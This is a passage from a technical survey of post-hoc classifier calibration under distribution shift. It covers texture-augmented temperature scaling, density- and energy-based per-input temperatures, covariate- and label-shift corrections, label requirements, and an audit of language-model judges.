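A calibrator can be made somewhat more robust to shift without data from the new distribution. Most methods for doing this lower the model's confidence, either on every input or on inputs that look unfamiliar. This usually helps, because models tend to be overconfident on shifted data. The simplest method adds some unrelated images to the calibration set, and in a large comparison on natural shifts it did at least as well as a specialised method. However, it often worsens calibration on source data, and it also worsens calibration on shifted data if the model is already underconfident there.

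### Fitting on perturbed images

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, fitted standard calibrators on validation images with added Gaussian noise. They used ten noise strengths, chosen so that the model's accuracy fell in equal steps from its normal level to chance, and pooled the ten versions with their original labels. The model makes many errors on the noisy images, so the calibrator usually lowers confidence more than one fitted on clean images.

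They tested the calibrators on other kinds of damage. For CIFAR-10 they rotated, sheared, moved or zoomed the images, and for ImageNet they used corruptions such as blur, fog and frost. The table gives the average ECE across all types and levels of damage for five of the 11 networks.

| Network | Unadjusted | Temperature scaling, clean images | Temperature scaling, noisy images | Isotonic regression, clean images | Isotonic regression, noisy images |
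|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 17.6% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 13.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 5.7% | 4.5% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| EfficientNet-B7, ImageNet | 9.2% | 13.5% | 7.4% | 13.2% | 4.9% |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 6.3% | 14.3% | 9.9% | 18.1% | 4.6% |

Fitting calibrators on noisy images lowered ECE for all 11 networks with isotonic regression and for nine with temperature scaling. It doubled the ECE of temperature scaling for VGG19 on ImageNet, probably because the best temperature for the noisy images was higher than the best one for the corrupted test images.

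When fitted on noisy images, temperature scaling also left ECE on clean images about as high as with no calibrator, while isotonic regression stayed well calibrated. Tomani and colleagues suggest that a single temperature is too inflexible to suit both clean and unrecognisable images. Isotonic regression can cut low confidences sharply while leaving high ones almost unchanged.

The method also improved every calibrator that Roschewitz and colleagues tried on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects from unusual angles and on unusual backgrounds. However, they note that such a calibrator can work only as well as the artificial damage matches the real shift.

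### Learning from several domains

If labelled data are available from several hospitals or cameras, the differences between them give some evidence about how the correct temperature varies. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, use this evidence in three steps:

1. Fit a separate temperature on each domain.
2. Label every example with its domain's temperature, and fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the network's features (the outputs of its second-to-last layer).
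3. For a new input, predict a temperature from its features and divide the logits by it.

The third step doesn't require knowing which domain the input came from. On microscope images of cells, one network's average ECE over 14 unseen experiments was 20.7% without calibration, 11.8% with a single temperature and 5.1% with predicted temperatures. The gain was smaller on photographs of landmarks, where a ResNet-50's ECE fell from 11.4% to 10.8% with a single temperature and to 9.8% with predicted temperatures.

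The ResNet-50's ECE on unseen domains of corrupted ImageNet also fell, from 5.7% with a single temperature to 4.6%. This test was fairly easy because the calibration data included the mildest and most severe versions of the corruptions, and the unseen domains were the severities in between.

Yu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the calibrator's error in a new domain. Besides sampling error, the bound has three terms: the average error on the known domains, the distance between the new inputs and the closest mixture of the known domains, and the error of the best single calibrator for both. The bound is therefore useful only if the new domain resembles such a mixture. Roschewitz and colleagues consider it highly impractical to require several domains that reliably capture the future shift.

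### Setting a temperature for each input

A single temperature above 1 lowers confidence on correct and incorrect predictions alike. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) trains a small network to predict a temperature for each input, so that confidence falls on likely errors and rises on likely correct predictions. Two methods designed for shift also set a temperature for each input, but use different signals.

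**Density-aware calibration** uses the distance from the training data. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, compute the temperature for input x as

T(x) = w_0 + Σ_l w_l s_l(x)

Here s_l(x) is the distance in layer l between x and its k-th nearest training example, with k between 10 and 200 depending on the dataset. The method fits the weights on clean validation images, then applies an ordinary calibrator to the rescaled logits. Clean images provide some information about shift because some of them also lie far from the training data, and the model tends to make more errors on those. The method assumes that this relationship between distance and error also holds at the larger distances found after a shift.

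Tomani and colleagues allow only positive weights, because a negative weight would give outliers high confidence. The temperature can therefore only rise with distance.

Averaged over clean and corrupted images, the method cut the ECE of temperature scaling from 6.6% to 4.8% for one ImageNet network and from 11.5% to 6.5% for one CIFAR-100 network. For some combinations ECE barely changed, and in one case with a more flexible calibrator it rose from 11.0% to 15.0%. The fitted weights concentrated on a few layers, which never included the logits, the only layer that most calibrators use.

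Later variants limit or replace the distance signal. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applies density-aware scaling to 3D object detection and bounds the correction so that outliers don't receive extreme temperatures. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) bases the temperature on how a prediction's confidence ranks among those of other predictions, which makes it less sensitive to a shift that rescales all the logits, provided the shift roughly preserves the order of the confidences.

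**Energy-based calibration** uses the overall size of the logits. The energy of an input is

F(x) = −ln Σ_k e^(z_k)

Two-class logits of (10, 8) and (4, 2) both give a confidence of 0.88, because softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits in each pair. Their energies are −10.1 and −4.1, because energy also depends on how large the logits are. *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (Kim and Kwon, 2024) found that energy separates correct predictions from errors, and familiar images from unfamiliar ones, better than confidence does.

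They fit one bell curve to the energies of correctly classified images and another to those of errors. The temperature is then

T(x) = T_0 − θ_1 P_correct(F(x)) + θ_2 P_error(F(x))

where T_0 is the ordinary fitted temperature, P_correct and P_error are the heights of the two curves, and θ_1 and θ_2 are fitted weights. An energy typical of errors raises the temperature, and one typical of correct predictions lowers it.

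Kim and Kwon added images that belong to none of the model's classes, such as house numbers or textures, to supply more errors. They used 100 of these images with 5,000 ordinary ones for CIFAR-10, and 3,500 with 12,500 ordinary ones for ImageNet. Averaged over clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a DenseNet-201's ECE was 12.9% without calibration, 9.3% with temperature scaling and 4.5% with their method. On ImageNet the figures were 7.0%, 5.5% and 4.9%.

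Adding density-aware calibration to the energy-based method lowered ECE on corrupted CIFAR-100 from 11.9% to 9.0%, but raised it on corrupted CIFAR-10 from 6.0% to 7.8% and on corrupted ImageNet from 5.0% to 5.7%. Only the energy-based method used the unrelated images, so its improvement over temperature scaling could have come from the images and not from the energy formula.

### A comparison on natural shifts

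Roschewitz and colleagues separated these two explanations by giving the same unrelated images to other calibrators. They also replaced artificial corruptions with natural shifts in eight tasks:

| Dataset | Task | Change from source to target |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 classes of animal | Different subtypes of each class |
| Entity30 | 30 broad classes | Different subtypes of each class |
| iCam | 182 classes of wildlife photographs | New locations and class frequencies |
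| DomainNet | 345 classes of object | From photographs to sketches, paintings and other images |
| CameLyon | Two classes of tissue slide | New hospitals and staining |
| CXR | Chest X-rays with or without a finding | New scanners, patients and prevalence |
| RETINA | Five grades of diabetic eye disease | New equipment, patients and prevalence |
| EMBED | Four levels of breast density | New scanners |

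They trained 420 models: 240 from scratch and 180 fine-tuned from foundation models. For each dataset and architecture, they used five training losses. Two were ordinary log loss and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies confidently. The other three used label smoothing, entropy regularisation (which penalises confident predictions) or both. They compared ten post-hoc methods, including versions of the same calibrator with and without unrelated images.

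The unrelated images came from a collection of textures. For temperature scaling, Roschewitz and colleagues gave each texture a target probability of 1/C for each of the C classes, added the textures to the calibration set and fitted T as usual.

Calibrators that used textures gave the best calibration under shift on all eight datasets, by both ECE and the Brier score. Temperature scaling with textures was the most consistent and did at least as well as the energy-based method. Across datasets and architectures, using textures made a statistically significant difference, but the choice among calibrators that used them did not. This suggests that much of the energy-based method's advantage came from the unrelated images.

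The textures helped whether or not they resembled the task's images. The best number of textures varied by dataset, but adding 10% as many textures as there were images in the calibration set gave a good trade-off between source and target calibration for most calibrators and datasets.

Density-aware calibration helped substantially on EMBED, made little difference on Living17, Entity30 and CXR, and worsened some calibrators on CameLyon. The results may be mixed because natural shifts don't always move inputs far from the training data in the network's features, which leaves less for a distance-based method to detect. Similarly, corruption changed the outputs of Lehmann and colleagues' satellite encoders relatively little.

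After post-hoc calibration, none of the special training losses consistently beat ordinary log loss. Without post-hoc calibration, training with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets. These unadjusted probabilities did not differ significantly, in the statistical test, from those produced by calibrators that used textures. Label smoothing and entropy regularisation discourage high confidence during training, while the calibrators do so afterwards.

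### Why textures raise the temperature

A model often assigns a texture confidently to one of its classes, but the target is an equal probability for each class. Raising T moves the prediction towards that target, so including textures raises the fitted temperature. Because the ordinary images are also included, the fitted temperature lies between the value that fits the source data and the value that textures alone would give.

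The earlier model that was right 90% of the time at a confidence of 0.95 shows the size of the effect. Its fitted temperature on source data was 1.34. Suppose an analyst adds textures equal to 10% of the calibration set, and the model is 95% confident on those too. With two classes, each texture counts as half correct, so the average accuracy that the calibrator tries to match is

(0.90 + 0.10 × 0.50) / 1.10 = 0.864

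The temperature rises to ln(0.95 / 0.05) / ln(0.864 / 0.136) ≈ 1.60. On the shifted data, where the model had 92% confidence and 70% accuracy, confidence now falls to 82% instead of 86%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 16 points to 12. On source data, however, confidence falls to 86% while accuracy is still 90%, so a calibrated model becomes underconfident by about 4 points.

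Roschewitz and colleagues observed this trade-off on five of the eight datasets (Living17, Entity30, CXR, RETINA and CameLyon). Methods that used textures had much lower calibration error under shift but sometimes substantially higher error on source data.

The textures contain no information about the coming shift. Adding more textures raises the temperature further, and the size of the correction also depends on how confident the model is on them. The method works when the shift causes more overconfidence than the model shows on source data, as in Su and colleagues' tests on unseen subtypes.

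### Foundation models and ensembles

Fine-tuning a foundation model avoids this trade-off. Roschewitz and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were better calibrated than models trained from scratch on both source and target data, whichever calibrator they used. The benefit came from pre-training rather than size, since among models trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. Textures still helped the fine-tuned models, and temperature scaling with textures had the best average of source and target calibration on six of the eight datasets.

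Ensembles also improved calibration on both source and shifted data. Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the predictions of three randomly chosen models and compared calibrating each model before averaging with calibrating the average. Calibrating before averaging gave lower ECE under shift on every dataset, while calibrating the average gave lower ECE on source data for five datasets.

Averaging lowers confidence when the members disagree, which probably explains both results. If two members give a class a probability of 0.9 and the third gives it 0.1, the average is 0.63. Members tend to disagree more on shifted data, so the ensemble becomes less confident there, whereas a fixed temperature does not adapt. Averaging calibrated members can leave the ensemble underconfident on source data. A calibrator fitted afterwards corrects this by raising confidence, but it also raises confidence on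 shifted data, where the lower confidence was useful.

The same reasoning may explain why textures did not help ensembles. Calibrating with textures often worsened ensemble ECE under shift, including on RETINA, EMBED and CameLyon, and worsened it even more on source data. The textures lower each member's confidence and averaging lowers it again, so the ensemble can end up underconfident. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, reports a similar problem when ensembles are naively combined with data augmentation. It also cites evidence that calibrating the members can ease the trade-off between accuracy and calibration under shift.

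Roschewitz and colleagues recommend temperature scaling with textures for a single model and, for an ensemble, ordinary temperature scaling of each member before averaging. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall.

### When a higher temperature is the wrong correction

A higher temperature helps a prediction only if the true probability is closer to an even split between the classes than the predicted one.

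If a model is underconfident on shifted data, a higher temperature increases its calibration error. Suppose its confidence is 70% and its accuracy is 80%. The temperature of 1.34 from the earlier example lowers confidence to 65%, and the temperature of 1.60 fitted with textures lowers it to 63%. The gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 10 points to 15 with the first temperature and to 17 with the second.

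Image classifiers are sometimes underconfident, though more often overconfident. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) notes that graph neural networks, which make predictions about items linked in a network, are frequently underconfident even on source data. A method that always lowers confidence would therefore be a poor default for them. Ordinary temperature scaling fails for them too once the distribution shifts.

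A model can also be underconfident in one group and overconfident in another. Suppose it makes every prediction with 80% confidence and is right 95% of the time in one half of the data and 55% in the other. Overall accuracy is 75%, so its ECE is 5%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy within the two groups is 20 points. A temperature of 1.26 lowers every confidence to 75% and brings the overall ECE to 0. The average gap within the groups remains 20 points for any shared confidence between 55% and 95%, because lowering confidence reduces the error in the overconfident group and increases it by the same amount in the underconfident one.

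A temperature for each input could do better if the signal used to set it separated the groups. Density-aware calibration would need the overconfident group to lie further from the training data, which may not be true with a spurious feature. A network that relies on backgrounds may place a waterbird on land close to the landbirds in its training data. The method would then leave the network's confidence high on the images it misclassifies.

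The result is different when "overconfident" and "underconfident" describe the probability of one class, as in the earlier example of chest drains. That model gives a probability of 0.75 to patients with a drain and 0.25 to those without. A higher temperature moves both towards 0.5, the correct value for both groups at the new hospital. If only 10% of each group were sick, it would move the 0.75 closer to the correct value but the 0.25 further from it.

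Temperature scaling never moves a probability across 0.5, so at that threshold, no temperature would help the underconfident Polish safety classifier *Baszta* detect the unsafe texts it missed.

The evidence for using textures as a default comes from image classifiers, most of which become overconfident under shift. Evidence on which post-hoc method is most robust is also limited elsewhere. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) keeps the model fixed and varies only the test conditions within one dataset. Temperature scaling tended to do better on calibration measures, but the results were too weak to support a general claim.

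## What can data from the new distribution add?

A few labelled cases from the new distribution can improve calibration substantially. Unlabelled cases can help too, but only under an assumption about what has changed. If only the frequency of the inputs has changed, an analyst can reweight the source data to resemble the target data. If only the class frequencies have changed, the analyst can estimate the new frequencies and correct each probability with Bayes' rule. Either correction can make calibration worse if its assumption is wrong. In a 2026 audit of language models as judges, neither correction improved on ordinary Platt scaling. A temperature fitted on 16 labelled cases gave the best average result.

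### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Unlabelled data show which inputs occur in the new distribution, but not how the labels depend on them. Afrin and Shihab prove that this limits every method that uses only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Suppose all the answers in a new task look identical to a judge, and either 25% or 75% of them are correct. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so any method must give the answers the same probability of being correct in both. A probability of 0.5 is off by 0.25 in each case, and any other value is off by more in one of them.

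Knowing the new class frequencies isn't enough to determine the corrected probabilities either. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, studies this problem in credit risk, where a lender may have an estimate of the future default rate but no labels for individual borrowers. In medicine, similarly, suppose a model gives half the patients at a new hospital a 20% probability of disease and the other half 60%, for an average of 40%, but 60% of the patients there are ill. Multiplying each probability by 1.5 gives 30% and 90%, while multiplying each patient's odds by 8/3 gives 40% and 80%. Both corrections produce the right average, and choosing between them requires an assumption about the shift.

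The two standard assumptions are covariate shift and label shift. A change in the link between a spurious feature and the label can violate both.

### Reweighting source data under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The labelled source cases therefore still show how labels depend on inputs, but the different kinds of input occur in the wrong proportions. An analyst can correct the proportions by giving each source case an importance weight

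w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

where P(x) and Q(x) are the densities of input x in the source and target distributions. If inputs like x are twice as common in the target distribution, each one counts twice.

The weights enter the fitting of a temperature through the loss. Let ℓ_T(x, y) be the log loss on input x with label y after dividing the logits by T. The average loss on the target distribution is

Σ_x Q(x) Σ_y Q(y | x) ℓ_T(x, y) = Σ_x P(x) w(x) Σ_y P(y | x) ℓ_T(x, y)

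The two sides are equal because Q(x) = P(x) w(x) by definition and Q(y | x) = P(y | x) by assumption. The right-hand side is an average over the source distribution, so the analyst can estimate it without target labels. The fitted temperature minimises Σ_i w(x_i) ℓ_T(x_i, y_i) over the labelled source cases. The same argument works for Platt scaling or any other calibrator.

In the earlier clinic example, half the source patients with a score of 0.7 have a true risk of 0.9 and half have a true risk of 0.5, but the lower-risk group makes up 80% of such patients at the new clinic. The weights are 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for the lower-risk group and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for the other. Among 100 source patients with this score, 25 of the 50 lower-risk patients and 45 of the 50 higher-risk patients are ill. The weighted frequency of illness is

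(1.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 45) / (1.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 50) = 0.58

This is the correct frequency at the new clinic. If every patient had this score, the weighted fit would give a temperature of about 2.6, which turns 0.7 into 0.58.

The densities are usually unknown, but a second classifier can estimate their ratio. The analyst trains it on inputs from both distributions to predict which one each input came from. If the training set contains the same number of inputs from each distribution, and the classifier gives input x a probability c(x) of coming from the target distribution, then w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

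Three papers from 2020 applied importance weighting to neural network calibration. Pampari and Ermon (2020) showed in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* that ordinary temperature scaling can fail on a network already adapted to the new domain. Their adaptation method had improved the network's accuracy there without making its probabilities reliable. They proposed weighting the source data, which works with any existing calibrator.

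In *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) derived an upper bound on the target calibration error under covariate shift and fitted the calibrator by minimising that bound. Their method, CPCS, estimates importance weights with a logistic regression that separates source inputs from target inputs.

Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, also found that domain adaptation improves accuracy but worsens calibration. Their method, TransCal, chooses the temperature that minimises an importance-weighted estimate of the calibration error. They designed this estimate to have lower bias and variance than earlier ones.

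Variance is a problem because a few source cases can carry most of the weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². In the clinic example, the 100 weighted patients have an effective sample size of about 74. If one kind of patient makes up 1% of the source data and 50% of the target data, each such patient has a weight of 50, and 1,000 labelled source patients have an effective sample size of only about 40. Capping the largest weights reduces the variance, but the weighted data then no longer match the target distribution.

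Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of target input that never occurs in the source data. For example, a hospital that treats only adults has no labelled data from children to reweight. The derivation above assumes that P(x) is above zero wherever Q(x) is.

### Correcting for new class frequencies under label shift

Under label shift, the inputs within each class stay the same, so the labelled source data still show how strongly each input points to one class or the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient with input x is ill are

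P(ill | x) / P(healthy | x) = [P(x | ill) / P(x | healthy)] × [p / (1 − p)]

where p is the share of patients who are ill in the source distribution. In the target distribution, the first factor is unchanged and the second becomes q / (1 − q), where q is the new share. Dividing one equation by the other gives

new odds = old odds × [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

In the earlier hospital example, the share of ill patients falls from 50% to 10%, so the correction multiplies the odds by 1/9 and turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.31. With several classes, the analyst multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

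*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) presented this correction for classifiers trained on data with unrepresentative class frequencies. Case-control studies produce such data because researchers choose how many sick and healthy people to include.

On the logit scale, prior correction adds a constant to every score. In the example, the constant is −ln 9, or about −2.2. It is therefore Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept set by the class frequencies. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it can't make this correction.

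The correction preserves the ranking of the cases. Tasche notes that the model's AUROC should be the same on both distributions if the shift is label shift. A clear difference in AUROC would therefore rule out pure label shift, though measuring the difference requires some target labels. An analyst who knows each case's group could also correct each group separately, using that group's class frequencies.

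### Estimating the new class frequencies

Saerens and colleagues also showed how to estimate the new class frequencies from unlabelled data, using a procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM):

1. Start with the source class frequencies.
2. Correct every target case's probability using the current estimate of the new frequencies.
3. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeat from step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

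Suppose half of the source patients are ill and a calibrated model gives every patient a probability of illness of either 0.8 or 0.2. It gives 0.8 to 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. If 10% of patients are ill at the new hospital, the model gives 0.8 to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of them. The first new estimate of the share who are ill is the average uncorrected probability, 36%. The next two estimates are 27% and 22%, and they continue to fall towards the correct 10%.

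EM can converge to the wrong prevalence if the model is miscalibrated on source data. Suppose the same model is overconfident and outputs 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. EM then estimates a prevalence of 23% instead of 10%, and a patient whose true probability is 0.31 gets 0.85. This happens because EM treats a score of 0.95 as much stronger evidence of illness than it is.

An older kind of method doesn't need calibrated probabilities. It uses the classifier's error rates on labelled source data, which stay the same under label shift. In the example, the model predicts illness for 80% of the ill, 20% of the healthy and 26% of the new patients, so the estimated share of new patients who are ill is (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 10%. The estimate becomes unstable when the model predicts illness at similar rates for ill and healthy patients.

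In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) compared the maximum-likelihood approach, which EM implements, with two modern methods based on error rates. They first calibrated the model on source data with bias-corrected temperature scaling, which adds an intercept for each class. With this step, maximum likelihood outperformed both alternatives across a range of datasets and shifts. They also proved that the likelihood is concave, so EM can't get stuck at a suboptimal local maximum.

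Zhang and colleagues propose an estimator that depends less on calibration. EM averages the probabilities of all classes, so every probability needs to be accurate. The new method counts only the predicted classes. It starts with the most confident predictions, estimates the class frequencies from them, and then uses the current estimate to correct the less confident predictions one at a time. It estimated class frequencies more accurately than EM on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. However, it assumes that most predictions are confident and that nearly all of the confident ones are correct.

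### Estimating calibration error without target labels

EM estimates class frequencies and then uses them to correct the probabilities. *LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the target calibration error under label shift and chooses the temperature that minimises it.

To do so, they need the frequency of each class among target cases with similar scores. For class c and one bin of scores, the estimate is

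(share of source cases that are in class c and in the bin) × (q_c / p_c) / (share of target cases in the bin)

where p_c and q_c are the old and new frequencies of class c. The numerator gives the share of target cases that are in both the class and the bin, because label shift leaves the distribution of scores within each class unchanged. In the hospital example, 40% of the source patients are ill and have a score of 0.8, and 26% of the target patients have that score. The estimated frequency is 0.40 × (0.1 / 0.5) / 0.26 = 0.31, which matches the prior correction.

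They tested the method on four datasets in which some classes were more common than others in the source data but all were equally common in the target data. Two were versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the rarest source class had a tenth as many images as the most common one. The other two were wildlife photographs and Amazon reviews with one to five stars. The table gives the calibration error summed over classes and averaged over four models. The values are not comparable between datasets because the number of classes differs.

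| Dataset | Unadjusted | Temperature scaling on source data | CPCS | TransCal | EM with bias-corrected calibration | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5 | 28.5 | 25.1 | 56.4 | 26.4 | 5.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.2 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Wildlife photographs | 19.4 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 14.7 | 19.3 | 14.7 |

LaSCal had a lower error than source temperature scaling on all four datasets, though EM did slightly better on two. TransCal, which assumes covariate shift rather than the shift tested here, did worse than source temperature scaling on three of the four.

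LaSCal's large advantage on CIFAR-100 may have come partly from making its probabilities less informative. Popordanoska and colleagues noticed that its fitted temperature there was much higher than those of related methods, and suspect the optimisation process is the reason. A very high temperature moves every prediction towards an equal probability for each class. When the classes are equally common, those probabilities match the base rate, so they are calibrated but uninformative.

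Temperature scaling also limits LaSCal when there are two classes. The method may correctly estimate that only 31% of patients with a score of 0.8 are ill, but no temperature can turn 0.8 into 0.31. LaSCal's error estimate could instead be used to fit a calibrator with an intercept, though this would change some predicted classes.

On tissue slides, the estimate tracked the true calibration error even when the ratio of healthy to tumour samples changed from 5:1 to 1:4. With only 1,000 samples it tended to be too high, and Popordanoska and colleagues give 4,000 as an example of a sufficient number. Any error in the estimated class frequencies, which are least reliable for rare classes, also carries over to the estimate.

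### When the assumed shift is the wrong one

Moreo compared these methods under both types of shift. For covariate shift, he fine-tuned three language models to classify reviews from one website as positive or negative, then tested them on mixtures of reviews from that website and another. The reviews came from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes, which cover films, and Yelp, which covers businesses. For label shift, he used ten tabular datasets and four kinds of classifier, and randomly varied the share of positive cases in the test samples.

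Under label shift, methods that assumed it did best. Among 16 methods, Moreo found the following average ranks by calibration error, where 1 would mean that a method always came first:

| Method | Assumed shift | Average rank under label shift |
|---|---|---|
| EM with bias-corrected calibration | Label shift | 5.5 |
| EM | Label shift | 5.7 |
| LaSCal | Label shift | 7.1 |
| CPCS | Covariate shift | 7.3 |
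| TransCal | Covariate shift | 8.8 |
| Platt scaling on source data | No shift | 9.8 |

LaSCal ranked lower by the Brier score, which fits the concern that it can reduce calibration error by making probabilities less informative.

The EM methods did poorly under covariate shift, as their assumption would suggest. More surprisingly, CPCS and TransCal, which both assume covariate shift, did not beat Platt scaling fitted on source data overall. They did beat it when the source was Yelp and the target was film reviews, where the topics differed most and Platt scaling did worst. LaSCal tended to do poorly in those cases. So even when a method's assumption is right, the extra error from estimating the shift can outweigh the benefit of correcting for it, especially when the shift is mild.

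The best methods under covariate shift came from neighbouring fields. Moreo proves that a perfect method for calibrating a two-class classifier on unlabelled data, estimating the class frequencies or predicting the classifier's accuracy can be turned into a perfect method for either of the other two. For example, the average of calibrated probabilities equals the share of positive cases. Conversely, applying a perfect estimator of this share to the cases with a given score gives the calibrated probability for that score. One of the most successful methods was an accuracy predictor that Moreo turned into a calibrator by applying it to each bin of scores.

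EM also failed badly in some cases of real label shift. On a dataset of yeast proteins, its estimate of the class frequency for a naive Bayes classifier was off by 51 percentage points on average, and calibration error was about three times as high as with Platt scaling. Naive Bayes is typically poorly calibrated, and bias-corrected calibration did not help in this case.

Calibrating for the target distribution before running EM could also be harmful. On one dataset, using LaSCal first raised the calibration error of a logistic regression from 1.0 to 23.8. Moreo suggests that this happens because EM needs probabilities calibrated on the source distribution. If LaSCal has already adjusted them for the new class frequencies, EM corrects for the same change again.

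### How many target labels a calibrator needs

An analyst with labelled target data can fit the calibrator to them directly, without assuming a type of shift. The number of labels needed depends on how flexible the calibrator is.

In *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, Sun, Song and Hero (2023) analyse a calibrator that sorts cases by score into bins with equal numbers of cases and replaces each score with the share of positives in its bin. They measure its error as the average squared difference between the new probability and the true frequency of positives at the original score. This error has two parts, calibration risk and sharpness risk. Calibration risk comes from noise in the observed frequencies and grows when each bin has fewer cases. Sharpness risk comes from giving the same probability to cases with different scores and grows when the bins are wider.

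With n labels and B bins, the bound on the total error is roughly proportional to B / n + 1 / B², ignoring logarithms. The best number of bins grows as n^(1/3), and the bound then shrinks as n^(−2/3). Reducing the bound by a factor of 10 therefore takes about 32 times as many labels.

Recalibration needs fewer target labels under label shift. Sun and colleagues fit the binned calibrator on plentiful source data, use the target labels only to estimate how common each class is, and then apply the prior correction to the calibrator's output. The part of the error that depends on the target sample shrinks as 1/n, so reducing it by a factor of 10 takes only 10 times as many target labels.

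They simulated a fall in the share of positive cases from 50% to 10%, with 1,000 source labels and 100 target labels.

| Calibrator | Calibration risk | Sharpness risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binning on source labels | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.019 |
| Binning on target labels | 0.002 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| Prior correction alone | 0.026 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Binning on source labels, then prior correction | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

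Binning on the 100 target labels did worse overall than using the source calibrator unchanged. With so few labels, the rule for choosing the number of bins allows only four or five, so the calibrator gives the same probability to cases with very different risks. Its calibration risk is low, but that measure doesn't reflect this loss. Prior correction alone also did badly because the original model was miscalibrated on source data.

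Calibrators with few parameters need fewer labels, provided their formula fits the data. In another simulation without shift, Sun and colleagues found that Platt scaling's error was about a seventh of binning's when its formula was right, and more than four times binning's when it was wrong. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it needs very few labels.

### An audit of language models as judges

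Afrin and Shihab tested several of these options on the language-model judges described earlier. Their full audit covered 13 judges, eight tasks and 1,176 transfers from one task to another. The judges were the eight from the main experiment, four newer open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and one commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The eight main judges also assessed answers from a second model.

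Each task had 40 questions. Calibrators from the old task used 24 of its questions. For the new task, 16 questions were available for calibration and the other 24 were the test set. The table shows results for the 448 main transfers, where the judges' unadjusted Brier score averaged 0.414.

| Calibrator | Data from the new task | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
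| Temperature scaling, old task | None | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling, old task | None | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, all seven other tasks | None | −0.163 | 17% |
| Importance-weighted Platt scaling | 16 unlabelled cases | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, then prior correction with EM | 16 unlabelled cases | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling, new task | 16 labelled cases | −0.171 | 9% |
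| Platt scaling, new task | 16 labelled cases | −0.136 | 12% |

The 16 labels gave the best average result and the fewest harmful transfers. Their advantage over a temperature fitted on all the other tasks was small compared with the uncertainty in both figures, so several labelled source tasks may be nearly as useful when no target labels exist. Temperature scaling did better than Platt scaling in every comparison where both were fitted on the same labels, probably because an intercept fitted on 16 or 24 cases is noisy and depends strongly on how many answers in that task are correct.

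Labels from the new task mattered more for the stronger judges. For the four newer open models, Platt scaling fitted on the old task made 55% of transfers worse and raised the Brier score by 0.018 on average, while fitting it on the new task lowered the score by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best unadjusted probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.232. Calibrating it on the old task raised the score by 0.052, and calibrating it on the new task lowered it by the same amount. A correction fitted on another task can do more harm when a judge's probabilities are already good, though one commercial model is little evidence for a trend.

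Importance weighting failed because the tasks did not overlap. The classifier that estimated the weights used the words in each question and could usually tell the two tasks apart perfectly. Every source question therefore looked unlike the new task, and after capping and rescaling, the weights were almost equal. Weighting changed almost nothing, so the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, a high value that would normally suggest reliable weights.

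To test their implementation, Afrin and Shihab built artificial shifts from the judges' real scores. Under a strong covariate shift that Platt scaling alone could not handle, estimated weights lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as well as the true weights. Under a mild covariate shift, weighting made no difference, because a calibrator that is right at every score stays right when the frequencies of the scores change. Under label shift, EM lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, and correction with the true class frequencies lowered it to 0.173. When they reversed the link between scores and correctness, weighting did not help, even in its ideal form. Since EM helped under artificial label shift, its failure on the real tasks suggests that the differences between those tasks were not label shift.

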